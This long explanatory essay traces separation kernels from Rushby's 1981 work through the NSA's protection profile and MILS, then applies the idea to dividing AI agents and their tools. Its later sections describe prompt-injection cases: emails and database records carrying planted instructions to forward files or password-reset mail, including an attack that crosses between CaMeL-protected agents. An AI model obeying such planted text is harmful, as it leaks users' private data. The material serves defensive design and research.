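# Rushby's separation kernel and the isolation of AI components

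## What is a separation kernel, and what problem was it meant to solve?

A separation kernel is a minimal operating-system core that keeps the programs on one computer apart and lets information pass between them only along explicitly allowed paths, called permitted channels. Each program runs as if it had its own machine, with a few known communication lines leading out of it. John Rushby introduced the idea and the name in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981), while he was at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne and funded by the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British defence laboratory. He called the isolated environments "regimes", but they are now usually called partitions. He also supplied a proof method called proof of separability. In 2007 the US National Security Agency wrote requirements for such kernels, the Separation Kernel Protection Profile (SKPP).

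The 1981 paper was an answer to a design that already had a decade of military money behind it, the security kernel.

### One policy for the whole machine

Time-sharing computers of the 1960s held several users' programs and data in one main memory, which worried the armed services. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) describe in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* how a panel under consultant James P. Anderson told the US Air Force in 1972 that no existing system could safely hold information that some of its users had no clearance to see. Every team that had tried to break into one had succeeded. The panel estimated that the resulting inefficiency cost $100 million a year and thought patching was probably futile. It took up a proposal by Air Force major Roger Schell to move all the security functions into a small, primitive operating system next to the hardware and make every other program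 send its security-relevant requests through it. If this security kernel was correct, the secrets would be safe even if the rest of the software was faulty or hostile. An early demonstration kernel from the Mitre Corporation had only about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions, so a mathematical proof of correctness looked possible.

Most of these kernels enforced a policy that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula had formalized at Mitre. Every program and file has a level, from unclassified up to top secret. A program may not read anything above its own level ("no read up") or write to anything below it ("no write down"). The write rule guards against Trojan horses, programs that do their advertised job while quietly copying secrets into an unclassified file. With paper documents, the services trusted cleared people not to do that. Nobody could check every program for such copying, but the rule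 made checking unnecessary.

Information can still leak through a covert channel, a path that the design never provided for communication. MacKenzie and Pottinger give the example of a file lock. While a top-secret program reads an unclassified file, the system rejects other programs' attempts to write to it. The top-secret program can therefore signal to an uncleared one, one bit at a time, by reading the file or leaving it alone. Military users considered any such leak unacceptable. Rushby argued that this pushed designers towards a kernel with a single system-wide policy, which the kernel had to obey as well as enforce because its own internal variables could leak information. A kernel at the University of California, Los Angeles, instead checked each access against recorded permissions and left policy to a manager program outside the kernel, but the model behind its proof could not represent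 covert leaks.

Even a line-printer spooler, the program that queues users' files for the printer, caused trouble for the single policy. If the spooler and its queue both sit at the highest classification, a user with a lower clearance cannot check a job's progress in the queue, since that would be reading up. So designers give each queued file its owner's level and leave the spooler at the top, where it can read everything. But the spooler then cannot delete files after printing them, because deletion alters something at a lower level and counts as writing down, so used files pile up. The practical solution was to declare the spooler a "trusted process" and exempt it from the rule.

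The spooler was not the only program that needed an exemption. In KSOS, a kernel-based system that Ford Aerospace was building for the US military, the exempt software also included backup programs and parts of a network interface. Every exemption enlarges the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software whose failure could break the system's security. A proof about the kernel then covers only part of that base, and Rushby complained that nobody had a theory of the rest. The existing models did not cover what properties a trusted process had to have, or how those properties combined with the kernel's. In the same month, Landwehr (1981) surveyed secure-system projects for the US Naval Research Laboratory in *Best Available Technologies (BATs) for Computer Security* and found that virtually all applications needed functions that violate the Bell–LaPadula model.

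The ACCAT Guard, a Navy project, shows the mismatch more clearly. A guard is a component on a permitted channel that checks what passes, and this one stood between a highly classified system and a less classified one. In Rushby's account, messages going up passed freely, while messages going down appeared on the screen of a human "Security Watch Officer", who decided whether to declassify and release them. But the designers based the Guard on KSOS, whose kernel permitted only the upward flow. The downward traffic, which was the reason for having a guard, had to travel through trusted processes written to get round the kernel, and verifying those took far more effort than planned. At the end of 1981 Landwehr listed the KSOS version as unfinished, with a prototype running on ordinary Unix. A smaller variant, the LSI Guard, was to run directly on the hardware with no kernel. Some of the trouble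 came from KSOS being slow (it had fallen far short of its performance target), so the Guard's history is only partly evidence against the policy.

Asking users to confirm risky actions did not solve the problem either. Landwehr reports that SIGMA, a military message system of the period, asked users to confirm any action that might cause an insecure flow, and most of them confirmed every request without thinking about what it implied.

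### Separate machines and a few wires

Rushby traced the problem to the attempt to make every part of a system follow the rules of the whole. What a secure spooler must do, for example, depends as much on its function as on the policy of the organization that owns it. So he began by imagining a system in which each user has a private, physically isolated machine with one line to a common file server. Users at different security levels have no line to each other. Only the file server, which runs a single program and no user code, can pass information between them, so only it needs verifying.

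A printer server can connect to the system through its own lines. It must print the right classification on each job's header page, keep parts of one job out of another, and never send one user's input back to someone else. It may also need to tell the file server to delete spool files at every security level. Previously, the spooler needed an exemption from the kernel's rule to do this. Now the deletion is a specific service between two known components, so a designer can work through its consequences.

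Because such components depend on one another, sceptics could object that no one can study them separately. Rushby replied that a kernel-based system contains the same dependencies in a less visible form. That seems right, but someone still has to state what each component must guarantee and show that the guarantees together satisfy the policy the owner wants. Thirty years later, in *From DSS to MILS*, Rushby (2011) still ranked a formal model for that step as the top research problem in the area.

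A kernel becomes useful again at this point because buying a computer for every component is often wasteful. The kernel reproduces the separate machines, and the lines between them, on one processor. No component should be able to distinguish this arrangement from the physically distributed one. The kernel contains no policy, and the trusted components need no special privileges from it. In *A Distributed Secure System*, Rushby and Randell named the two jobs separation and mediation. Designers can also achieve separation without a kernel by using different machines, using one machine at different times and wiping its memory in between, or encrypting data on a shared line.

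A system built on a separation kernel still needs some mediation. Rushby (1984) explains why in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, using the analogy of an office where untrusted clerks, each cleared to a certain level, fetch folders from vaults. A guard in the hallway can check every trip. Alternatively, the architect can lay out the corridors so that each office door leads only to the vaults its clerks may enter, which in simple cases makes the guard unnecessary. A problem arises when the unclassified vault has a filing clerk who keeps the folders in order. A Secret-level clerk, who is allowed to read there, can ask for the 5th, 14th, 9th, 7th, 13th and 1st smallest folders. As positions in the alphabet, these numbers spell ENIGMA, so the Secret-level clerk has passed a secret word to the unclassified filing clerk using only permitted requests. Components that provide a service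 across levels therefore usually have to be trusted themselves. The trusted computing base consists of the separation kernel and all of these components, and the advantage is that each is small enough to examine separately.

### The encryption device

The 1981 paper's main worked example is a device that sits between a host computer and a network and encrypts the host's traffic. An outgoing packet passes through the device as follows.

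1. The "red" side receives the packet from the host as readable text. It contains the protocol and buffering software for the host's line.
2. The red side passes the body of the packet to the "crypto", a trusted hardware unit that encrypts it.
3. The red side sends the header by another route, the "bypass", which carries unencrypted text. The two sides need this line to co-operate in handling packets.
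4. A "censor" in the bypass checks that whatever passes looks like a legitimate protocol exchange.
5. The "black" side receives the encrypted body and the readable header and transmits both over the network.

User data must never reach the network in readable form. The red software is too large and complex to verify, so the design must allow for the possibility that it will send data straight through the bypass. But the red side must communicate with the black side, or the device is useless. The requirement is therefore that only two channels connect them, one through the crypto and one through the censor. Rushby doubted that the security models of the day could express this. It is obvious on a wiring diagram, where the most important feature is the absence of a direct line from red to black.

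The division also changes how much software the owner has to trust. A diagram in Rushby's *An Appreciation of Some of Brian Randell’s Contributions To Computer Security* shows the undivided version with the operating system, network stacks, utilities and compiler runtime in one box, all of it trusted. In the divided version, the censor is the only software component with a security-critical task, and it runs on a kernel that must also be correct.

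The censor reduces leakage but doesn't end it, because a malicious red side can still encode data in its choice of valid headers. Rushby (1982), in *Proof of Separability*, follows the computer scientist Butler Lampson in describing this kind of leak as piggybacking on a legal channel, for example by varying the length of messages. Rushby claimed that a fairly simple censor can cut the illicit bandwidth to an acceptable level, but he gave no figure. The acceptable level depends on the secret, since a rate far too slow for stealing a file may be ample for stealing an encryption key. The kernel cannot prevent this leak because it uses a channel that the kernel is meant to provide.

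### A kernel in 5K words

Rushby could point to a working example, the Secure User Environment (SUE), built at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment for applications like the encryption device. It ran on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer. By leaving features out, its designers kept it to about 5K words of memory, roughly ten kilobytes, including its stack and data.

Each partition ran one fixed program in a fixed region of memory, so the SUE needed no paging or virtual memory management. It did no scheduling either, because partitions took turns and each ran until it chose to hand over the processor. This made the kernel simpler but let one partition stall the rest, which Rushby treated as a reliability problem, since the whole machine served a single function. By the reasoning of the 1982 paper, it also weakened security. If one partition can affect how long another waits, and the other can detect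 the delay, the first can send it signals. Rushby held that simple kernels could not completely exclude such timing channels.

The SUE's boldest omission was direct memory access, by which a device reads and writes memory without going through the processor. On a PDP-11, this access uses absolute addresses, so it bypasses the memory protection that keeps partitions apart. Conventional kernels guarded against this by handling all input and output themselves, which added much of their complexity. The SUE's designers banned direct memory access and used special-purpose hardware to make up the lost speed. Every device then belonged permanently to one partition, which controlled it through ordinary protected memory locations. The kernel only had to catch interrupts and pass them to the right partition.

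A separation kernel resembles a virtual machine monitor, such as IBM's VM/370, which gives every user a simulated copy of the underlying computer. Rushby noted that, unlike a virtual machine monitor, a separation kernel need not provide exact copies of the hardware, or even make its partitions alike, but must provide communication channels between some of them. The channels matter because, as Landwehr observed, experience showed that isolation was rarely the only requirement. Where it was, he judged virtual machines the best available approach.

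The SUE is evidence only that the approach works for a small machine with one fixed job, and Rushby recommended the approach chiefly for such systems. A general-purpose design that he and Brian Randell built on the same principles did badly in British government trials in 1994, with problems of reliability and speed but no reported leaks. In Rushby's account, the first site had faulty encryption keys and network interfaces and found the system too slow, the second lost key packets under heavy load, and the third gave up because of the trouble at the other two.

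### The question for AI

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools, which are outside programs or services such as a browser, an email account or a code interpreter. The model works from its context, the text it receives at one time, which includes instructions, retrieved data and the results of earlier tool calls. Prompt injection occurs when the model treats text in that data as instructions, for example when an incoming email tells the agent to forward the user's files to a stranger. An agent that reads the email, has the files in its context and can also send mail is rather like the encryption device with red (unencrypted) and black (encrypted) data in one box. Can designers keep the components of such a system apart with assurance comparable to a separation kernel's?

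## How is separation proved and certified?

Rushby requires a separation kernel to make the shared machine indistinguishable, to each component, from a private one. This requirement is precise enough to prove that a kernel meets it. The proof starts with complete isolation, where no information passes between partitions, and then adds the permitted channels.

### One machine, several views

Rushby began with a simple definition of isolation: what each partition sees depends only on its own input. In a machine with two partitions, RED and BLACK, RED must see the same results in any two runs where its own input is the same, even if BLACK's input differs.

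Because simple kernels cannot exclude timing channels, Rushby weakened his definition of separation to compare only the order in which outputs change, not how long each one lasts. For example, the outputs 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 count as 1, 2, 3. He also allowed one of the two runs being compared to stop early, because a partition might crash the machine or loop forever. A kernel proved to meet this definition may therefore still allow timing channels and denial of service.

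Proof of separability compares the real machine with an imaginary private machine for each partition, because checking this definition directly would mean reasoning about endless sequences of outputs. An abstraction function takes the complete state of the real machine and returns the state of the private machine that the partition appears to have. REDABS(s) is RED's view of state s, and BLACKABS(s) is BLACK's. Programmers already used such functions to prove that code correctly implements a data type, but a separation kernel needs one for every partition, all valid at the same time.

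Rushby gives six conditions. Stated for RED, they are as follows, and the same six must hold for every other partition.

1. When RED is active in state s and the machine performs an operation op for it, RED sees what its private machine would have done: REDABS(op(s)) = REDOP(REDABS(s)), where REDOP is the private machine's version of op.
2. When another partition is active, RED's view does not change: REDABS(op(s)) = REDABS(s).
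3. If two states look the same to RED, they still look the same to it after the same input arrives from the devices.
4. Input from other partitions' devices makes no difference to RED's view.
5. If two states look the same to RED, RED's devices produce the same output in both.
6. If two states look the same to RED and RED is active in both, the machine performs the same operation next.

The two equations are not enough by themselves. Rushby (1981) points out in *Verification of Secure Systems* that anyone could satisfy them for any system by giving each partition an imaginary machine with a single state that never changes. The conditions on input, output and the choice of operation prevent this by requiring the imaginary machine to behave like the real one as seen from its devices. They also bring interrupts into the proof. Earlier methods left interrupts out, although break-in exercises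 had found that systems were often weakest in handling such low-level details.

Rushby acknowledged a gap in the mathematics. His proof that conditions of this kind guarantee isolation covers only machines that receive all their input at the start. Real machines receive input while they run, and he could not find a similarly simple definition of security for them from which to derive the conditions. Instead, he adapted the conditions from the simpler case and argued that they were the right ones.

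### A swap with numbers

The registers, small and fast stores inside the processor that every partition uses in turn, illustrate the method. When a partition gives up the processor, an operation called SWAP copies the registers into that partition's save area and loads the values saved earlier for the next partition. A partition's view of a register is therefore the real register while the partition is active and the copy in its save area while it waits.

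Suppose there is one register. RED is active with 7 in it, and BLACK has 3 saved.

| | Active | Register | RED's save area | BLACK's save area | RED's view | BLACK's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | RED | 7 | old value | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| After a correct swap | BLACK | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| After a faulty swap | BLACK | 7 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 7 |

The correct swap changes the register and a save area but neither view. RED was active, so the first equation applies to RED and holds if SWAP does nothing on RED's private machine. The second equation applies to BLACK, whose view is 3 before and after.

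The faulty swap saves RED's 7 but doesn't load BLACK's 3. RED's view is still correct, but BLACK's view changes from 3 to 7 during an operation that the machine performed for RED. That breaks the second condition, since BLACKABS(op(s)) is 7 and BLACKABS(s) is 3. It also leaks information, because RED could have left any number for BLACK to read.

Access control verification, an older method, checks that each partition can reach only its own blocks of memory. It would miss a kernel's failure to save and restore the registers. Rushby notes that the proof for his example kernel still holds without the lines that do this.

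Information flow analysis, the method that KSOS's developers used, has the opposite problem and rejects even the correct swap. The analyst gives each variable the colour of a partition and checks that operations performed for RED touch only RED variables. But SWAP has to fetch BLACK's 3 while RED is still the active partition, so it touches both colours. The analysis tracks colours but not values, so it can't take into account that BLACK gets back the same 3 it left, which is what makes the swap safe.

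A kernel could also securely clear the register at every swap, since each partition would always resume with a zero. But a kernel that offers both kinds of swap is insecure, because RED can choose whether BLACK resumes with 3 or with 0 and so send it a bit. Each operation is secure alone, so a method that examines operations one at a time cannot find the flaw. Proof of separability reveals it because BLACK's view before the swap would have to equal both 3 and 0.

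Information flow analysis caught a subtle leak in the first version of Rushby's example, where partitions drew memory blocks from a common pool. One partition could signal to another by taking and releasing block 0 while the other kept trying to take it. Rushby concluded that any limited shared resource will leak information unless every partition has a quota and the kernel can honour all the quotas at once. His repaired kernel assigns each partition fixed memory in advance. He still recommended information flow analysis for ordinary trusted programs, such as one that forwards messages between security levels, because these run inside a partition and do not have to manage the hardware.

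Supporters of the analysis avoided the swap problem by applying it to a high-level description in which every partition has its own registers. A second proof then had to show that the real kernel matched the description. For a separation kernel, the first step is close to a tautology, so nearly all the work is in the second, which is much more expensive. The KSOS contract asked only for "illustrative" proofs of the second step, which Rushby attributed to cost and a belief that careful coding would be enough. For the small systems he had worked with, he thought these priorities were backwards, because the high-level design was obviously secure and all the danger was in the code that handled memory, devices and interrupts.

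### Cutting the wires

The encryption device needs permitted channels as well as isolation. The proof must show that these channels exist and that there are no others, which is harder than showing that there are none.

Rushby reduced the problem of proving that two partitions communicate only through permitted channels to the easier problem of proving that they are isolated. Two partitions can communicate only if one can write to some object, X, that the other can read. Rushby replaced X with a new object, X1, wherever the sender refers to it, and with another, X2, wherever the receiver does. This is like cutting a wire and leaving two loose ends. If the partitions are then completely isolated, X was the only channel between them; otherwise, there is an illicit path somewhere.

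In Rushby's example kernel, only partition 0 can use the WRITE operation, which copies a register into X, and only partition 1 can use READ, which copies X into a register. The cut replaces X with two objects, so that WRITE writes to one and READ reads from the other, which no operation writes to. A proof that the altered kernel isolates its partitions, together with a check of which partition can use each operation, shows that the original has exactly one channel, from partition 0 to partition 1.

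The argument is indirect because it draws a conclusion about one kernel from a proof about another, which nobody will run. Rushby conceded that some readers might find it specious. The argument assumes that the two kernels differ only in the renaming and that the designer understands every consequence of that difference. A designer who renames the wrong references will fail to prove isolation, but won't get a false proof. The conclusion has the same limits as the isolation proof, so timing channels may remain. It also doesn't restrict what the sender puts into X.

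The permitted channel can also have flaws. If the censor checks a message in place and then copies it to the black side, the red side could alter the message between the check and the copy. Rushby offers two remedies. The censor can read each message only once, or the kernel can provide a buffer that only the red side can add to and only the censor can remove from. If the designer chooses the buffer, the kernel's proof has to cover it too.

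Rushby also suggested a quicker method: dropping the second condition for the one operation meant to carry information, such as a WRITE from RED to BLACK. He called this ad hoc, and it is also looser than cutting the wire, since nothing then limits what else WRITE may change in BLACK's view.

The encryption device needs a property now called intransitive noninterference. One component does not interfere with another if the second would observe the same things had the first done nothing. Conventional flow policies are transitive, so if information may flow from red to the censor and from the censor to black, it may also flow directly from red to black, which the device is meant to prevent. Under intransitive noninterference, red may influence black only through named intermediaries, here the censor and the encryption unit.

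A formal test takes any sequence of actions and deletes every red action with no intermediary's action after it. Black must observe the same things as before. In the sequence "red, black", the red action is deleted. In "red, censor, black", it stays, because the censor may have passed something on. The property therefore restricts the route information takes, but the censor determines what content gets through.

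### The NSA's profile

Rushby's method gives a developer something to prove, but a buyer also needs to know what evidence to ask for. The NSA's Information Assurance Directorate addressed this need in its *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* (2007), or SKPP. A protection profile lists the requirements for one class of product under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited*, by Levin, Nguyen and colleagues, several of whom wrote the SKPP, explains their choices and describes a four-year project that began in 2003, with a team from the Naval Postgraduate School and the MITRE Corporation.

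A kernel that meets the profile reads its policy at start-up from configuration data, which lists the partitions, what belongs to each, and which flows are allowed. The kernel allows no flow by default. Each flow has a subject (an active program), a resource (such as a block of memory) and a mode (such as read or write). The partition-to-partition (P2P) rules state which partitions may read from or write to which others. The subject-to-resource (S2R) rules do the same for individual programs and resources, because two programs in one partition may need different access.

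The 2004 draft required both sets of rules to permit a flow:

allowed(subject, resource, mode) = S2R permits it **and** P2P permits it for their partitions.

In September 2006 the NSA told the team to rank the rules by precedence, so that the profile would resemble the access rules of other operating systems. An S2R entry could now be "allow", "deny" or blank. The final text lets a developer enforce partition rules alone or choose a "least privilege" configuration. The least privilege configuration permits a flow if its S2R entry is "allow", or if the entry is blank and the P2P rule allows the flow.

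A program m runs in partition 1. The P2P rules let partition 1 read and write its own memory, including block B, and read partition 2's memory, including block C. They do not let it write to partition 2.

| Request by m | P2P rule | S2R entry | 2004 draft | Final, least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read C | allow | allow | allowed | allowed |
| Read C | allow | deny | refused | refused |
| Write B | allow | blank | refused | allowed |
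| Write C | no permission | blank | refused | refused |
| Write C | no permission | allow | refused | allowed |

The last row matters most because it changes what a security officer can learn from the short table of partition rules (P2P). Under the draft, the system would allow nothing outside that table, however complicated the rules for individual programs became. In the final version, a single S2R entry can open a path between partitions that the P2P table does not show. Levin and colleagues had objected that the order of precedence was arbitrary and that a profile should not dictate it. They point out that vendors can still make the draft's strict rule their default, since it allows nothing that the final version forbids.

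The trusted processes of the old security kernels reappear in the SKPP as trusted subjects. For every configuration, the SKPP requires someone to identify a partial order among the permitted flows, which is an arrangement with no loops. Any subject that can cause a flow against this order must be trustworthy enough for the value of the data it can reach. Levin and colleagues give the example of three partitions whose flows form a loop. If the flows from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 are the basic order, the program in partition 3 that sends data back to 1 must be trusted, because the kernel carries that flow without checking its contents. This still improves on KSOS, because the configuration identifies the program and can limit it to the flows it needs.

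They also list "partial order" among the profile's errors. A partial order that contains flows from partition 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 must also contain a direct flow from 1 to 3, which a designer with a guard in partition 2 would want to forbid. They propose requiring only that the flows have no loops, which allows intransitive policies.

The Information Assurance Directorate asked for several kinds of evidence:

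- The developer must supply a formal, mathematical model of the security policy.
- The developer must search systematically for covert channels between partitions and estimate the worst-case capacity of each, and an NSA evaluator checks the analysis. If channels remain, the programs on the machine must be trustworthy enough to outweigh the risk that they will use them.
- Tests must reach down to the source code, and independent evaluators must run every one of them again.
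- NSA staff must try to break in, at the level of a highly capable attacker.
- The hardware counts as part of the product, so the developer must specify and test it too.

The profile covers timing channels, which Rushby's proof does not, but its treatment of covert channels is weaker. It requires a limit on their capacity and lets the developer set that limit. A formal model of the policy is also weaker than a proof that the code obeys it, which researchers later produced for the seL4 kernel.

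Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B, a real-time operating system used in aircraft, was certified against the SKPP in 2008 and again in 2011. The first certificate was disputed because it listed the product at "EAL6+", meaning level 6 of the seven Common Criteria evaluation assurance levels, with additions. The SKPP draws on levels 6 and 7 but adds so many requirements of its own that it claims no level. When Levin and colleagues asked about the discrepancy, the certification body replied that the vendor's security document covered the intent of all the level 6 requirements and some from level 7. Levin and colleagues answered that nobody had published criteria for converting an SKPP evaluation into an assurance level. "High robustness", the US government's own top category, is the better-supported label.

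The NSA withdrew the profile in 2011, stating that conformance alone did not give enough confidence that a larger system built around the product would protect national security information. Green Hills, which sells the kernel, has continued to cite the certification in its marketing.

The profile itself contains a better defence. The Information Assurance Directorate had excluded the larger system from the evaluation from the start. That system's designers were responsible for writing configuration data that matched their policy, and the evaluators did not judge whether they had succeeded. On this view, the NSA withdrew the profile for lacking something it was never meant to provide. That is fair to the profile, but it doesn't help a buyer much, because a certified kernel configured with a direct channel from the red side to the black side will send secrets across it, as specified.

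## How could an AI agent and its tools be divided in the same way?

A separation kernel enforces whatever diagram its owner gives it, so someone has to draw a good one first. MILS, originally short for Multiple Independent Levels of Security, is an architecture that US defence researchers and contractors developed around separation kernels. It starts with the diagram. *The MILS Component Integration Approach to Secure Information Sharing* (Boettcher, DeLong and colleagues, 2008) divides the work into two steps.

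First, the designer draws the components as boxes and the permitted channels as one-way arrows, as though each box had its own machine and the designer could add as many boxes as needed. The designer tries to keep the trusted boxes and their policies as simple as possible. A box may change only its own memory. It may read only that memory and whatever other boxes have sent it along the arrows.

The designer then decides which boxes may share hardware and how to keep those boxes separate. If every program can be inspected beforehand, analysing the code may be enough. Unknown or untrusted programs need a separation kernel or separate machines.

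Vendors can supply evidence for individual guards and kernels, but the system's builder still has to show that the parts together enforce the owner's policy.

The order of the steps matters for AI agents. If a designer skips the diagram and puts a whole agent in one sandbox, the user's request, a stranger's email and the ability to send mail are all in the same compartment.

### Confining the code an agent runs

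Agents write and run programs, and a prompt injection can lead an agent to write a hostile one. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) considers how to confine such an agent on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. It assumes that after a successful injection, the attacker controls everything the agent does.

An ordinary container gives a program its own view of files and the network, but all the containers on a machine share the host's operating-system kernel. gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host's kernel. Kata Containers gives each workload a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel.

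| Method | What the isolated programs share | What the owner must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Hardware and the host's kernel | The host's kernel, container software and hardware |
| gVisor | Hardware and, indirectly, the host's kernel | gVisor, the host's kernel and hardware |
| Lightweight virtual machine | Hardware and the software that runs the virtual machines | That software, the host's kernel beneath it and hardware |
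| Separation kernel | Hardware, divided into partitions | The separation kernel, its configuration and hardware |

A single flaw in the host's kernel can let a program escape from a container. gVisor exposes less of that kernel to attack because it handles the program's requests itself, though this slows programs that make many requests. Podala Narasimha compares the designs but gives no measured attack rates.

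A separation kernel has the smallest trusted computing base of the four, at a few thousand lines of code according to Boettcher and colleagues. But an SKPP kernel reads its partitions from a configuration at start-up. Podala Narasimha recommends a new sandbox for every session, because one that persists can carry contamination from one user to the next. gVisor or a virtual machine is therefore more practical for code that an agent writes while it works. A separation kernel would suit parts that seldom change, such as a guard.

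All four methods can leave covert channels in shared hardware. In Boettcher and colleagues' example, one program empties the processor's cache, a small fast memory, to signal a 1 and leaves it alone to signal a 0. Another program reads the bit by timing its own memory accesses.

Sandboxing has a more basic limit when an assistant's job includes sending mail. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that permits outgoing mail also permits a plausible email containing stolen data. Such an assistant therefore also needs internal divisions.

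### One context for every tool

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, May 2026) looks for such divisions in existing agents. It compares the model to an untrusted user, the software that runs the agent's loop to a kernel, and the model's context to a program's memory. It examines four open-source agents that run on a user's machine: OpenClaw; IronClaw, a security-focused reimplementation of OpenClaw; Nanobot, a minimal agent; and NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox.

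An operating system gives each program its own memory, so programs in a chain share only what they explicitly pass on. Pirch and colleagues found no deliberate isolation policy in the four agents they examined. Tools called one after another left their results in the same context, where one tool's output could influence how the next was used. Summarizing a full context sometimes removed material, but only as a side effect.

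The researchers also tried 16 attacks on each agent, using malicious add-ons or messages from people allowed to contact it. They counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of three trials. All 16 attacks succeeded against OpenClaw, and seven succeeded against each of IronClaw and Nanobot. NemoClaw's results show why a sandbox around the whole agent is not enough. It resisted four of the five sandboxing attacks, which targeted things like the agent's code and stored credentials, but none of the five attacks on the separation between users, add-ons and the agent's memory. Most of these attacks exploited the software around the model, so they don't measure how much harm a shared context causes by itself.

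Pirch and colleagues propose giving each tool call a context that contains only the data it needs, with explicit inputs and outputs. A partition inside an agent would then be a separate model call with its own context. The surrounding software would have to put the right text in the right context, but the model wouldn't have to distinguish instructions from data, which current models cannot do reliably.

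### CaMeL

CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning) divides an agent in roughly this way. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper. CaMeL builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to use two models and let only one read untrusted text. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison explains CaMeL with the example of a user who wants to send a meeting reminder to Bob, whose address is in the user's latest email.

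1. The planning model receives the request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it in a variable that the planning model cannot read.
3. The interpreter gives the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and asks for an address. The answer goes into another variable hidden from the planning model.
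4. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. Bob's address came from an email, so it counts as untrusted.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the tool, its arguments and their tags. If the address isn't one the user already trusts, the policy can block the message or the system can ask the user.

The tags and policies fix a weakness in Willison's original proposal. With only the two models, a malicious email could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The plan would then send the message there, even though the email could not add a step to the plan.

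Seen as a separation design, CaMeL puts the two models in different partitions and gives the interpreter both jobs that Rushby kept apart, separation and mediation. In this respect the interpreter is closer to the older security kernels, and its tags resemble their classification labels. But it does not impose one rule on the whole machine, because designers can write a different policy for each tool.

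### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, messaging, banking and travel software, plus versions of those tasks with prompt injections. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports a rerun in which none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. Without attacks, CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks and SecureClaw completed 59.

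In *CaMeLoT* (2026), Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues reran CaMeL with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and got a better result, with 49 of 97 tasks completed. In 22 of the other tasks, the plan didn't do what the user had asked. In another 17, both CaMeL and their extension of it blocked the plan on security grounds, although there was no attack. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with "comparable task performance", which is hard to reconcile with either rerun.

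In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured attacks with and without the defence. They rearranged AgentDojo so that a coordinating agent hands work to specialists, such as an email agent and a calendar agent, and ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and setting. The last column of the table gives results for multi-CaMeL, their extension of CaMeL to groups of agents.

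| Model | Successful attacks, no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without added defenses, so CaMeL has little room to improve the strongest models' results on this benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this does not show immunity, since attackers who adapted their methods in a large public competition succeeded against every frontier model. The case for CaMeL is that an email cannot add steps to the plan even when it fools the model that reads it.

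The drop in performance is clearer on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial equipment tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by a further 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data, and some tasks turned out to need an extra step. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without any policies on data. Such policies could add refusals like the 17 on AgentDojo.

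Planning ahead is harder still for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write branches in advance for whatever the screen might show. The plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, the divided agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

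### Channels between agents

The few attacks in the table that got past CaMeL all crossed from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrate the problem with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The user asks the coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent fetches the records, which include an attacker's instruction to email the data to an outside address. So far the instruction is only data, and neither agent's planner reads it.

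The coordinating agent then inserts the summary into its request to a notification agent. That agent's planner treats the whole request as coming from its user, so it follows the attacker's instruction and adds a step that emails the data out. The system leaked data even though each agent followed its own rules, and MILS leaves this problem to the system's builder.

Multi-CaMeL splits the channel between agents into one part for instructions to the receiving planner and another for data that the planner cannot read. The interpreter must reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The current interpreter can miss a dependency when untrusted data determines which branch of a program runs, so it may not always enforce this rule.

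Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the plan before it runs. It turns the plan into a finite model and uses a model checker, which examines every possible path through the model, to test rules such as "get approval before disconnecting a computer". CaMeLoT could reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies for tools that change something. The other six depended at least partly on facts known only when the plan runs.

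### An assistant that reads an inbox

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) lists what attackers might want from an email assistant: to steal private mail, send messages in the user's name, or hide messages from the user. Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarize this week's emails about Project A and send the summary to a colleague, Dana. A stranger has sent an email with "Project A" in the subject line and instructions in the body for the assistant to find the latest password-reset message and forward it to an outside address.

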